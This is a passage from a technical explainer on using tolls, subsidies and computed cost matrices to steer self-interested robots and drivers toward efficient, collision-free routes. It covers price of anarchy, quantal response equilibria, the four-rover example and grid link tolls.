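The marginal-cost toll has a higher price of anarchy than no toll in every column. The best local tolls do almost as well as the global ones, which helps a designer who doesn't know where each robot is going. Fixed tolls also do well when costs rise gently, and they can be very simple. For a link with cost ax² + bx + c, with no negative coefficients, the best fixed local toll is 3a.

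Paccagnan and colleagues show how the marginal-cost toll can do harm in a two-agent network, where each link costs an agent the number of agents on it. The worst equilibrium has a total cost of 2 without the toll and 6 with it. The following layout gives the same figures. Robots A and B start in different places and are going to the same dock. Each can take its own direct link to the dock or a detour of three links, two to the other robot's starting point and then that robot's direct link.

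Suppose both robots take their detours. No link carries more than one robot, so neither pays a toll and each has a cost of 3. If A switched to its direct link, it would share that link with B at a cost of 2, so without a toll A would switch. The marginal-cost toll adds 1 for sharing, which raises the cost of the direct link to 3, so A no longer gains by switching. The same is true of B. With the toll, both robots can therefore stay on their detours for a total cost of 6, although the total would be 2 if both went direct.

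A fixed toll would not have this effect, because a robot would pay it three times on the detour and only once on the direct link.

The toll can make the worst case worse even with only two robots. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, found that the price of anarchy without tolls is 2 for affine costs and at most two agents. With the marginal-cost toll, it is at least 3, as the example above shows.

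The better tolls come from a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Let f(k) be the cost of a link plus its toll when k robots use it. Suppose u robots use the link in equilibrium and v would use it in the best arrangement. In simplified form, the designer looks for a function f that never falls as k rises, and the largest number ρ for which

v · c(v) − ρ · u · c(u) ≥ v · f(u + 1) − u · f(u)

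for every possible u and v. Now add up both sides over all links. In equilibrium, no robot gains by switching to its path in the best arrangement, so the right-hand side adds up to at least zero. The left-hand side must therefore also be at least zero, which means that the lowest possible total cost is at least ρ times the equilibrium total. The price of anarchy is then at most 1/ρ, and the toll on each link is f(k) − c(k).

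These figures are for the worst network, and results in a particular warehouse may be much better. Paccagnan and colleagues note an earlier result that marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of agents grows on a fixed network. Their own worst cases use networks that change with the number of agents. The marginal-cost toll is therefore a safer choice for a large fleet in a building with fixed aisles than for four robots at a doorway. They also leave open whether a toll designed to improve the worst equilibrium makes the better ones worse. A designer who can steer the robots to a good equilibrium may still prefer the marginal-cost toll, because it guarantees that the best arrangement is an equilibrium.

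### How easily the worst equilibria break

In the example with detours, each robot faces a cost of 3 whether it stays or switches. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that in any game that reaches the worst-case price of anarchy, every agent is likewise indifferent between its equilibrium path and its path in the best arrangement. The result covers games without tolls and games with marginal-cost tolls, the best local tolls or the best fixed tolls.

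This equilibrium breaks easily because the robots are indifferent between their paths. If A happens to take its direct link, B's detour ends on a link it shares with A, and B would face a cost of 5 by staying on the detour. B's direct link is empty and has a cost of 1, so B switches, which puts both robots in the best arrangement. Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare, because the costs must match exactly, and that agents may avoid them by choosing at random among paths tied for the lowest cost.

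This helps only in the very worst case. Suppose the first two links of each detour cost slightly less, so that the whole detour costs 2.5. With the toll, switching to the direct link would still cost 3, so each robot has a clear reason to stay on its detour. The total cost is 5, which is 2.5 times the minimum, and choosing randomly between paths of equal cost no longer helps because the two paths now have different costs.

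Hill and colleagues measure this with a stability margin. They add up what each agent would lose by switching alone to its path in the best arrangement, then divide the sum by the total cost of the equilibrium. In the modified example, the margin is 0.2. In their calculations for eight agents and costs up to cubic, the bound on the price of anarchy falls as the margin rises under every toll they tested, so an equilibrium cannot be both very inefficient and very stable. Many equilibria between these extremes are still inefficient enough to matter to a warehouse operator and stable enough to last.

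### Why a common toll cannot break a tie

In the original two-corridor game, where a collision adds 5 to each robot's cost, suppose the designer charges both robots a toll t for using the short corridor. If B takes the short corridor with probability p, A expects to pay 2 + t + 5p there and 8 − 5p in the long one. The two are equal when

p = (6 − t)/10.

The robots collide with probability p² + (1 − p)², as the table shows.

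| Toll on the short corridor | Probability that each robot takes it | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

A toll of 1 helps slightly, a toll of 2 cancels that benefit, and higher tolls do harm. When the toll is above 6, the only equilibrium is for both robots to take the long corridor, where they collide every time.

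Charging for the collision itself does little better. The marginal-cost toll charges each robot 5 whenever they share a corridor. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot then takes the short corridor with probability 0.55, and the collision probability falls only from 0.52 to 0.505, while each robot's expected cost, including the toll, rises from 5 to 7.5. A collision charge of 95 would raise the expected cost to 52.5, and the robots would still collide just over half the time.

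A common toll leaves two identical robots in identical positions, so both still choose with the same probabilities. With two corridors, no such toll can bring the probability that they choose the same one below one half. More corridors would help, since the minimum with m corridors is 1/m.

A toll on one named robot removes the tie, as the earlier toll of 7 on B did. Any toll on B above 6 is enough, because the short corridor then always costs B more than 8, the most the long corridor can cost it. With a toll below 6, the reverse outcome, with B in the short corridor and A in the long one, remains an equilibrium because B would rather pay the toll than collide with A.

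B's owner may object if B always has to take the longer route. If the robots make the trip often, the designer can charge A and B on alternate trips, so that each has an average cost of 2.5 per trip.

### Whether payments count as a loss

The price-of-anarchy figures above include delays but not tolls. Chandan and colleagues state the usual convention that incentives change what users pay but not how the designer measures the system's performance. This makes sense if the money stays within the system, though it is less convincing to the agents who pay.

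In Pigou's example, the toll lowers the average travel time from 1 to 0.75. Half the drivers also pay a toll of 0.5, which averages 0.25 over all drivers. Travel time and toll together average 1, the same as before, so the whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll. When traffic is light, the toll can leave drivers worse off. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) considers the same two roads with at most half the usual traffic. All drivers then take the narrow road with or without the toll, which is also the best arrangement. The toll changes nobody's route, but it doubles each driver's total of travel time and toll.

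Cole and colleagues argue that tolls should be left out of the total only if the designer can return the money to the users, for example by refunding everyone equally. Some charges cannot be refunded, such as the time robots lose when a warehouse operator holds each one at a gate for ten seconds to discourage use of an aisle.

Refunds are also more awkward with few agents. In a large stream, a driver's own toll has almost no effect on their refund. With two robots and an equal split, each robot gets back half of its own toll, so the toll on B in the corridor game would have to exceed 12 instead of 6 to have the same effect.

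If the designer cannot refund the tolls, Cole and colleagues prove that marginal-cost tolls never help a stream of traffic with affine costs and a common start and goal. Delay plus toll is always at least as high as delay alone would have been. The proof compares full traffic without tolls to half the traffic with them:

1. On a link that costs ax + b, the marginal-cost toll is ax, so a driver faces 2ax + b.
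2. If only half the traffic travels, in the same proportions as without tolls, the link carries x/2. The driver then faces 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b, which is the cost with full traffic and no toll.
3. The same routes are therefore an equilibrium, and half the traffic with tolls bears the same cost per driver as the full traffic without them.
4. Adding the other half of the traffic cannot lower the cost per driver.

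Other tolls can help drivers even without a refund, as Braess's paradox shows. One unit of traffic can take an upper or a lower route. The upper route starts with a link whose delay is x, the amount of traffic on it, and ends with a link whose delay is always 1. The lower route has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. A shortcut with no delay runs from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one, so a driver can use both links with delay x and avoid both with delay 1. Every driver does so and has a total delay of 2. A toll of at least 0.5 on the shortcut splits the traffic evenly between the original routes, which reduces each driver's delay to 1.5. Nobody pays the toll, because nobody uses the shortcut. Marginal-cost tolls produce the same traffic pattern, but each driver pays 0.5 in tolls, so delay and toll again add up to 2.

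The useful toll here has the same effect as closing the shortcut. Cole and colleagues prove that when each link's delay is an affine function of its traffic, the best non-refundable tolls never do better than removing the right links. When delay rises more abruptly, as on a link that is free-flowing up to a point and then jams, tolls can do far better than closures. Even with affine delays, no fast method for setting tolls can guarantee a result within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

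The tolls each agent pays can also be limited. *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games*, by Fotakis and Spirakis, gives a fast way to compute tolls that make the best arrangement an equilibrium when a finite number of agents share a start and goal. In any pure equilibrium under these tolls, an agent's tolls add up to no more than the delay on the slowest path, though its tolls and delay together can still be much higher than its delay alone.

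### Tolls or subsidies

In Pigou's example, a subsidy of 0.5 on the wide road lowers its cost to 0.5, and the traffic again splits in half. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* gives a five-link example in which selfish traffic has a total delay of 1 and the minimum possible is about 0.683. Either a marginal-cost toll or a suitable subsidy reduces the delay to that minimum.

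Tolls and subsidies differ when the size of the incentives is limited. The paper limits the incentive on each link to a fixed fraction of the link's cost, and proves that the best subsidies then offer better guarantees than the best tolls, provided that all users respond to money in the same way. On Pigou's roads with a limit of one half, for example, a toll can make the narrow road seem at most 1.5 times as costly, so drivers compare 1.5x with 1. Two thirds of them take the narrow road, and the average travel cost is about 0.78. A subsidy can make the wide road seem half as costly, which is what the best split requires, so the average is 0.75.

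Tolls work better than subsidies when users differ in how much they care about money and the designer does not know by how much. The paper proves that large enough tolls can effectively eliminate the harm from these differences, but that subsidies, however large, cannot do so in general.

For example, suppose every driver on Pigou's roads gives a toll only half the weight that the designer expected. The ordinary toll of x then leaves two thirds of the traffic on the narrow road. If the designer instead charges 10 on the wide road and 20x on the narrow one, that share falls to about 55%. If drivers give tolls twice the expected weight, the narrow road gets 33% of the traffic under the ordinary toll and 51% under the large ones. Because the large tolls are much bigger than the travel times, how each driver weighs money against time matters less. However, a driver now pays about 10 in tolls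 for a trip with an average travel time of 0.75, which is hard to justify unless the designer returns the money to drivers.

A subsidy has the opposite problem, since the designer has to pay for it. The saving from better routes may cover it, as it would if the warehouse operator pays for collisions. The paper also suggests charging a fixed fee to join the scheme and paying the subsidy as a rebate. If drivers on Pigou's roads pay 0.5 for every trip and get it back when they take the wide road, the designer loses nothing, and nobody can profit by making extra trips. For the drivers, though, this is the same as a toll of 0.5 on the narrow road.

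## Working back from a chosen outcome: the four rovers

A designer setting a marginal-cost toll starts from the delay on each link, and the routes follow from the toll. The designer can also start from the routes and compute charges that make them an equilibrium. This is an inverse game problem, which means finding costs that would produce a given behaviour, whereas game theorists usually know the agents' costs and look for the equilibrium.

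Researchers also use inverse games to explain behaviour they have observed. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), which applies the idea to traffic simulation, looks for how much weight each player gives to factors such as risk and comfort, so that the observed choices fit an equilibrium. Many different costs can fit the same behaviour, as Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*. This makes it hard for an observer to identify the true costs, but it lets a designer choose the smallest charges that produce the desired routes.

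### The rovers and their paths

*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four rovers at the north, south, east and west points of a circle of radius 1. Each rover's goal is the opposite point. They start together and move at the same speed. A rover can go straight across, a distance of 2, or follow the circle clockwise or counterclockwise, a distance of π (about 3.14). The rovers meet at the centre if all four go straight, but stay a quarter of the circle apart if all four go counterclockwise.

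A rover's cost for a path is the path's length, b, plus charges that depend on the other rovers' paths. The interaction matrix, C, lists a charge for each combination of two rovers and their paths, such as what the north rover pays for going straight when the east rover goes counterclockwise. A positive entry is a toll and a negative one is a subsidy. With four rovers and three paths each, C has 12 rows and 12 columns. If the other rovers randomise, a rover faces the average charge.

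Yu and colleagues start with every entry of C at zero, so the rovers bear none of the cost of a crash.

The rovers also misjudge costs slightly. Each one adds a random error to the cost of each path and takes the path that then looks cheapest. With errors of a standard type, the Gumbel distribution, a rover chooses a path of cost c with a probability proportional to

e^(−c/λ),

where λ is the noise level. This is the logit choice rule. When λ is close to zero, the rover almost always takes the cheapest path, and when λ is very large, it chooses almost at random. Yu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a path that costs 0.1 more than another is about 2.7 times less likely, and one that costs 0.5 more is about 150 times less likely. Without charges, each rover therefore goes straight with probability

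1 / (1 + 2e^(−(π − 2)/0.1)) ≈ 0.99998,

and the four rovers meet at the centre almost every time.

If every rover's probabilities follow this rule, given the probabilities of the others, the rovers are in a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the concept in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and fitted it to data from various experiments. They also showed that, with logit errors, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

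The good fit to experiments is weaker evidence than it may seem. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the concept can fit any behaviour in any game unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the errors. The logit rule is one such assumption, and it makes testable predictions. For example, a rover should never prefer a longer path to a shorter one when there are no charges. But the size of the charges depends on the noise level, and the value of 0.1 is an assumption of the example, not a measurement of real rovers.

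### How large the charges must be

Suppose the other three rovers go counterclockwise. The fourth will do the same if that path is the cheapest once it has taken the charges into account. Let s be the amount by which the charges for going straight exceed those for going counterclockwise, and let ε be a safety margin. The designer needs

2 + s ≥ π + ε, so s ≥ π − 2 + ε.

The smallest surcharge on the straight line is therefore π − 2, or about 1.14, plus the margin. The clockwise path is as long as the counterclockwise one, so its surcharge only has to equal the margin. The designer can use a toll on the line, a subsidy for going counterclockwise, or a mix of both, because only the difference in charges between the routes affects the choice.

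The margin matters because the rovers make errors. The table shows the effect of different margins at a noise level of 0.1, assuming for simplicity that surcharges don't depend on what the other rovers do.

| Margin | Surcharge on the line | Probability that a rover goes counterclockwise | Probability that all four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
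| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.987 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

With a surcharge of exactly π − 2 and no margin, all three paths cost the same and each rover picks one at random. That surcharge is enough for perfectly rational rovers that break ties in the designer's favour, but nearly useless for these rovers.

Going clockwise by mistake is also more dangerous than going straight by mistake. A rover that goes clockwise while the others go counterclockwise meets all three of them head-on, an eighth, a quarter and three eighths of the way round the circle. A rover that goes straight crosses the centre alone. At a margin of 0.5, at least one rover goes clockwise in about 2.6% of runs. Raising only the clockwise surcharge from 0.5 to 1 would cut this to about 0.02%, so it makes sense to use a larger margin for the more dangerous path.

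### Ruling out other equilibria

Even if the target is an equilibrium, the rovers may settle on a different one. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers which equilibrium the people around it are heading for and joins it, much like the wheeled robot that swapped places with a person. Yu and colleagues instead choose charges that leave only one equilibrium, so the rovers don't need to infer which one the others are heading for.

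They prove that there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium if the noise level is above zero, each rover's own block of C is symmetric, and C + Cᵀ is positive semidefinite. Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. The last condition means that zᵀCz is at least zero for every list of numbers z. Their proof relies on an older theorem about concave games, but there is a more direct argument, which *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses for a related class of games:

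1. Suppose x and y are both equilibria, each written as a list of all the rovers' probabilities. By the logit rule, λ times the logarithm of a path's probability equals minus the path's cost, plus a constant that is the same for all of that rover's paths.
2. Subtract the equations for y from those for x. The path lengths cancel, so the costs differ only by C(x − y).
3. Multiply each line by the matching entry of x − y and add everything up. The constants disappear because each rover's probabilities add up to 1 in both equilibria. What remains is

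λ · Σ (xₖ − yₖ)(ln xₖ − ln yₖ) = −(x − y)ᵀC(x − y).

4. The left side is positive unless x and y are the same, because a larger number has a larger logarithm. Under the condition, the right side cannot be positive. So x and y must be the same.

The two-corridor game, with its cost of 5 for sharing a corridor, fails this test because zᵀCz is −20 when z is the change from one pure equilibrium to the other. So penalizing both robots whenever they meet, the obvious way to discourage collisions, does not satisfy the condition. The condition is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary. The corridor game has only one at noise levels above 2.5, though it has three at 0.1.

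If no charge depends on a rover's own probabilities, the condition holds only when, between each pair of rovers, one receives whatever the other pays. This suggests a simple scheme for the four rovers, though the scheme is not from the paper. A rover that goes straight pays (π − 2 + ε)/3 to each rover that goes counterclockwise, and a rover that goes clockwise pays ε/3 to each rover that goes counterclockwise. With a margin of ε = 0.5, these payments are about 0.55 and 0.17.

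If the other three rovers go counterclockwise, the straight line costs 2 + 1.64 = 3.64, the clockwise path also costs 3.64, and the counterclockwise path costs 3.14. If the other three all go straight, the straight line costs 2, but a rover that goes counterclockwise collects 1.64, for a net cost of 1.50. In both cases, going counterclockwise is cheaper by 0.5. The designer never pays or collects anything, and the rovers make no payments when all four follow the target.

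Requiring a single equilibrium also limits which outcomes the designer can target. The rovers' positions differ only by a quarter turn, so if they all face the same charges, all four must choose routes with the same probabilities, as identical warehouse robots must. "All go counterclockwise" meets this condition. To make "one goes straight and three go round" the only equilibrium, the designer would have to charge one rover differently from the others.

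### Computing the charges

Yu and colleagues compute C in two ways. The simpler method applies when the designer can name one path for each rover. It looks for the smallest matrix, measured by the sum of its squared entries, that satisfies two requirements:

- the target path is cheaper than each alternative by at least ε, if the others follow the target
- C meets the condition for a single equilibrium.

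This is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix of unknowns must be positive semidefinite. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and standard software solves it reliably.

The other method applies when the designer can score outcomes but cannot name one path per rover. The designer chooses a function that is lower for better outcomes and a cap on the size of C. The problem then has two levels, because the designer chooses the charges and the rovers' equilibrium depends on them. The algorithm repeats four steps:

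1. Compute the equilibrium for the current charges.
2. Work out how the score would change with a small change in each entry of C.
3. Change C slightly in the direction that improves the score.
4. Remove whatever part of C violates the condition for a single equilibrium, and shrink the matrix if it exceeds the cap.

Step 2 is the difficult one, because a new charge has indirect effects. If a toll makes the north rover less likely to go straight, the average charges for the other three change, so they adjust too, which in turn affects the north rover. Yu and colleagues avoid following this chain by differentiating the equilibrium condition itself. In equilibrium, x = f(−(b + Cx)/λ), where f is the logit rule. If C changes by a small amount dC, then x changes by an amount dx that satisfies

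(I + JC/λ) dx = −J dC x/λ,

where I is the identity matrix and J describes how f responds to small changes in its input. Solving these linear equations gives the direct and indirect effects together.

The calculation depends on the noise. Perfectly rational rovers would ignore any toll on the straight path below π − 2 and all abandon the path just above it, so a small change in the toll would usually have no effect and the algorithm would have no slope to follow. Noise smooths out the jump, but at a level of 0.1 the slope is still very uneven. With no tolls, the probability of going straight falls at a rate of only about 0.0002 per unit of toll. When all three paths cost the same, the rate is about 2.2, or roughly 10,000 times as high.

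Yu and colleagues used both methods on the rovers and found the same trade-off, in which larger charges bring the equilibrium closer to the target. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from another. Both methods needed careful tuning, the first through the margin and the second through the cap. C measures only the charges on the list, not what the rovers pay. In the scheme with payments between rovers, a larger margin increases C but makes actual payments rarer.

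Only the gradient method could handle their other example, in which three companies deliver packages by drone in nine areas of Austin, Texas. A unit of service costs a company 1 in its home area, 1.5 in a neighbouring area and 1.8 in any other area. A company's probabilities now represent how it divides its fleet. Without charges, it gives a neighbouring area less than 1% of the service it gives its home area. The designer wants fair coverage but does not care which company provides it. The score is therefore the sum over all areas of one divided by the total service there, which becomes very large if any area gets almost no service. As Yu and colleagues raised the cap on C, service became almost equal across the nine areas.

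The gradient method may stop at a local optimum because the problem is not convex. In some related problems, researchers can avoid the two levels. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) studies games that satisfy a general form of the same uniqueness condition. If the costs in such a game are quadratic, the paper's method can infer them from the agents' best responses by solving a single semidefinite program.

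Differentiating an equilibrium is much harder when there are several. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, point out that the set of Nash equilibria can consist of separate pieces, which may appear or vanish as the designer varies the incentives. They use correlated equilibria instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. These equilibria form a single convex set, and Thoma and colleagues always select the most random one. They trained one neural network to predict that equilibrium and another to choose incentives using those predictions.

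In one test by Thoma and colleagues, two players each choose a machine for a job, and jobs on the same machine delay each other, much as robots do in a shared corridor. One network predicts the players' behaviour, and a second sets taxes to reduce the finishing time of the busiest machine. Judged by the first network's predictions, the taxes did no harm in 88% of games and cut the finishing time by 0.339 on average. When Thoma and colleagues computed the equilibria with a precise solver, the figures fell to 57% and 0.096. They suspect, from a similar gap in another test, that the second network exploits errors in the first. Yu and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it recomputes the equilibrium at every step, though this would take much longer in large games.

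### A toll on an empty shortcut

An easier way to send the rovers round the circle would be to leave C at zero and change b, for example by adding a fixed toll of 1.64 to the straight line. Yu and colleagues mention this option but reject it. They argue that the rovers would then choose a longer path whatever the others did, and that this has no meaningful interpretation in path planning.

This objection is weak here, though it is reasonable for collisions in general, since a path is only dangerous if another robot is on it. When all four rovers go counterclockwise, the straight line is empty, and a rover that switched to it would cross the centre alone. The charges in C have to make that switch unattractive, so they must deter the rover from using an empty shortcut, just as a fixed toll would.

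The paper does not test whether the lone rover would hit one of the others near the edge of the circle, but point-sized rovers moving at the same speed would not collide. If the north rover goes straight and the others go counterclockwise, all at a speed of 1, only the west rover could be in its way. The west rover passes the south point at time π/2, or about 1.57, and the north rover gets there at time 2. The two are closest at about time 1.8, when their centres are 0.29 apart.

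On a circle with a radius of 10 metres, the gap would be 2.9 metres. Rovers wider than that would touch, so the toll would then have a safety purpose. But if the north rover started 0.3 later, the gap would widen to 0.46 and the rover would still arrive 0.84 sooner than by going round.

The lone rover's route saves distance without making anyone else worse off. The table compares this arrangement with the two in the paper. Its last column assumes that the rovers themselves bear the loss from a crash and that each loses more than π − 2.

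| Arrangement | Total distance | Crash | Equilibrium without tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four go straight | 8 | Yes | No |
| One goes straight, three go counterclockwise | 2 + 3π ≈ 11.42 | No | Yes |
| All four go counterclockwise | 4π ≈ 12.57 | No | No |

In the middle arrangement, a second rover that went straight would shorten its path by π − 2 but meet the first at the centre. If a crash is worse for it than travelling that extra distance, it stays on the circle. A rover that turned clockwise would travel just as far and run into others, and the rover already going straight has the shortest path. No rover then gains by switching, so the arrangement is an equilibrium without any tolls. It also has the lowest total distance possible without a crash, because any two rovers going straight would reach the centre at the same moment.

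The target that Yu and colleagues chose is 1.14 longer in total, and it is not an equilibrium without tolls. If rovers dislike crashes enough, the designer needs tolls only because of this choice of target.

That target is still defensible because the better arrangement has eight versions. Any one of the four rovers can go straight, and the others can go either clockwise or counterclockwise. The rovers would have to settle on the same version, which is the coordination problem of the two corridors with more robots.

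Suppose the rovers have agreed to go counterclockwise if they go round, a crash adds 5 to the cost of each rover involved, and nothing determines who may go straight. In the equilibrium where all four randomise in the same way, each goes straight with probability 0.083, and at least two of them crash at the centre in about 3.7% of runs. Each rover's expected cost, including crashes, is π. The chosen target, in which all four go counterclockwise, has the same cost but no crashes. The target's advantage is larger if the rovers have not agreed on a direction.

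### Choosing a better target

A designer can also optimise the target outcome. In *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (2021), a manipulator chooses both the equilibrium and the payoffs that produce it, aiming to keep its own cost low.

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives the least that a designer who can pay agents but cannot charge them must pay to make a target path the best choice for every agent, whatever the others do. This minimum is the sum of the most each agent could gain by leaving the target while the others keep to it. If the target is already an equilibrium, no agent can gain by leaving, so the minimum is zero.

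For the rovers, the formula gives very different prices for the two targets. If the target is for all four to go counterclockwise, each could gain π − 2 by going straight instead, so the designer must pay a total of 4(π − 2), or about 4.57, on every run. If the target is for the north rover to go straight, and crashes cost more than π − 2, the designer pays nothing.

The zero price is possible because the designer promises payments it never has to make. In an example much like the two corridors, Monderer and Tennenholtz have two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. Each provider gives half the benefit if both agents use it. The designer promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with the slow one, so they choose different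 providers and the designer pays nothing.

The same promises would separate the robots in the two corridors, but they would also create an incentive to cause collisions. If robot A receives 10 for a collision in the short corridor, its net cost there is 7 − 10 = −3, compared with 2 without a collision. A's owner would therefore profit whenever B entered the short corridor by mistake, and might try to cause this. The method also requires the designer to observe every outcome and the agents to believe that the designer will pay.

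These promises favour the north rover on every run, but a lottery could make the arrangement fair. Before each run, the designer draws one rover at random to go straight and tells the other three to go counterclockwise. A rover told to go round knows that another rover will be at the centre, so it has no reason to disobey if a crash is worse for it than travelling an extra π − 2. This is a correlated equilibrium, and it needs no tolls. Each rover travels 2.86 on average, compared with 3.14 if all go counterclockwise. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a designer with a suitable device for sending recommendations can secure any correlated equilibrium at no cost.

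The lottery is probably the best of these targets for rovers that can receive a signal. It is as fair as the original, and each rover's average path is about 9% shorter. The all-counterclockwise rule is better for rovers that cannot receive a signal, or that are too wide to pass each other near the edge of the circle.

A designer may want agents to keep randomising on their own, for instance so that traffic uses every road. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) find the smallest change in payoffs that makes a chosen mixed strategy the only equilibrium of a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every action in a player's mix must do equally well, and every other action must do strictly worse. A further condition rules out other equilibria. Such a change exists only if both players randomise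 over the same number of actions. For example, no payoffs could produce a game whose only equilibrium has one player always taking the same road while the other randomises between two.

Wu and colleagues require the game to have only one equilibrium so that the players will find the target whatever method they use to solve it. They also warn that a malicious party could use the same technique to steer players towards an outcome that suits it. Their result does not apply directly to the rovers, which all benefit from avoiding a crash and so do not have opposed interests.

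Yu and colleagues call their work a preliminary proof of concept. They concede that finding suitable costs is trivial when the target is one specific path for each rover, because the designer can give those paths the lowest costs. The four rovers are such a case, and the calculation with π − 2 needs no semidefinite program. The drone example better demonstrates what the method adds.

They also note that their method produces one desired equilibrium, not a set of equilibria that share a desired property. With the rovers, the designer's real aim is to avoid a crash, and every outcome with one rover on the straight line achieves that. A method that accepted any of these outcomes would not need to impose the longer route on every rover.

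Finally, the method has to list every path of every agent. Three paths per rover are easy to list, but a robot crossing a street grid of 10 by 10 blocks has 184,756 shortest paths, and C would need a row and a column for each. *Cost Design in Atomic Routing Games* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to networks by setting costs on links instead of whole paths.

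## Tolls on a grid: by link, by place and by moment

A designer who cannot list every path can put tolls on parts of the map instead. The street grid of 10 by 10 blocks has only 440 links, counting each direction of travel separately. An agent adds up the tolls along a path as it does the travel times, so an ordinary shortest-path calculation still finds its cheapest route.

### Tolls on links

In *Cost Design in Atomic Routing Games*, Yu and colleagues represent each agent by its flow, the probability that it uses each link. To describe a route, the flow must carry one unit from the start to the goal, and the flow into every other junction must equal the flow out. A link's cost to an agent is a basic cost, b, plus charges proportional to the agents' flows. The charges again form a matrix, C, which now has a row and a column for each combination of agent and link instead of for each path.

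We can state the equilibrium without listing paths by giving each junction j a number v(j), the agent's lowest cost of reaching its goal from there. A link from j to k can be on a cheapest path only if its cost equals v(j) − v(k), so in equilibrium every link either has this cost or has no flow. The number of these conditions grows in proportion to the map's size, while the number of paths grows exponentially.

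Either-or conditions are as awkward for a gradient method as perfectly rational rovers were, so Yu and colleagues smooth them with an entropy term, which has much the same effect as the rovers' random errors. If c is the cost of the link, its flow becomes

x = e^((v(j) − v(k) − c)/λ − 1),

where the values of v adjust so that the flows still form a route. The flow now falls gradually as the link becomes a worse choice. The method then adjusts b and C by the same kind of gradient steps as for the rovers.

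Yu and colleagues tested the method with two agents on a 3 × 3 grid, which has 24 links, and with four agents on a 5 × 5 grid, which has 80. The designer chose a target path for each agent. When the researchers put the resulting costs into the original game, without the entropy term, the agents' equilibrium paths matched the targets on both grids. This check is useful because real agents would respond to the costs, not to the smoothed version of the game.

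Both tests are easy to solve, though, because the designer may set each agent's basic cost for each link anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Setting it to 0 along the agent's target path and 0.1 everywhere else makes the target the lowest-cost path, without any charges in C. A harder test would require the same link tolls for every agent, or would score outcomes without naming paths, as in the drone example.

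The method also has some technical limits. Each step requires the solution of a system of linear equations, and Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that the system has a unique solution, so the gradient may not exist. They use an approximate inverse that always exists and report that it works well. The problem is probably numerical, because their own conditions do guarantee a unique solution in exact arithmetic. If there were two solutions, the difference d between their flows would satisfy

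dᵀ(C + λD⁻¹)d = 0,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the link flows. The uniqueness condition on C, which is the same as for the rovers, makes the left side positive unless d is zero.

At very low noise, flows on unused links are so close to zero that D⁻¹ becomes enormous and the equations are hard to solve accurately. The exponentials can also overflow. With λ at 0.0001, a trial value of v that is 0.1 too high multiplies a flow by e^1000, or about 10^434, but standard computer arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about 10^308. Yu and colleagues therefore keep λ above 0.0001.

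Even with exact arithmetic, a gradient method can stop at inefficient tolls. Suppose traffic is a continuous stream and two links each have a delay equal to their share of it. If the tolls differ by more than 1, all traffic takes the link with the lower toll. A small change in either toll moves nobody, so the method has no slope to follow, although an even split would halve the total delay. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) gives a two-link example in which almost all the points where the gradient method can stop are inefficient. Adding an entropy term restores some slope, but the slope may be too small to help.

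The designer's score also doesn't have to reflect the agents' interests. In *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026), for example, a road authority sets link tolls to maximize revenue.

Researchers have tuned link costs for far more robots when one operator controls the whole fleet. *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) sets a weight for each move in a warehouse, including waiting, so that robots avoid congested areas. In one simulation, 240 robots share a 33 × 36 map, and each gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its last one. Good weights encourage robots to travel the same way along an aisle, and *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs* (2026) also decides which aisles should be one-way. These robots respond to the weights because their operator programs them to, but a contractor's robot would have a reason to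 do so only if the weights were real charges.

### Tolls on a place at a moment

The link costs above do not depend on when agents travel. *Multi-Agent Path Finding for Self Interested Agents* (Bnaya, Stern and colleagues, 2013) instead has the designer publish a penalty table, which lists the charge for occupying a given place or link at a given time step.

Their agents are much simpler than the players in a Nash equilibrium. Each one takes the path with the lowest sum of travel cost and penalties and ignores all other agents until it runs into one. One of the agents involved, chosen at random, then goes first and reserves its next few steps, and the others replan around it.

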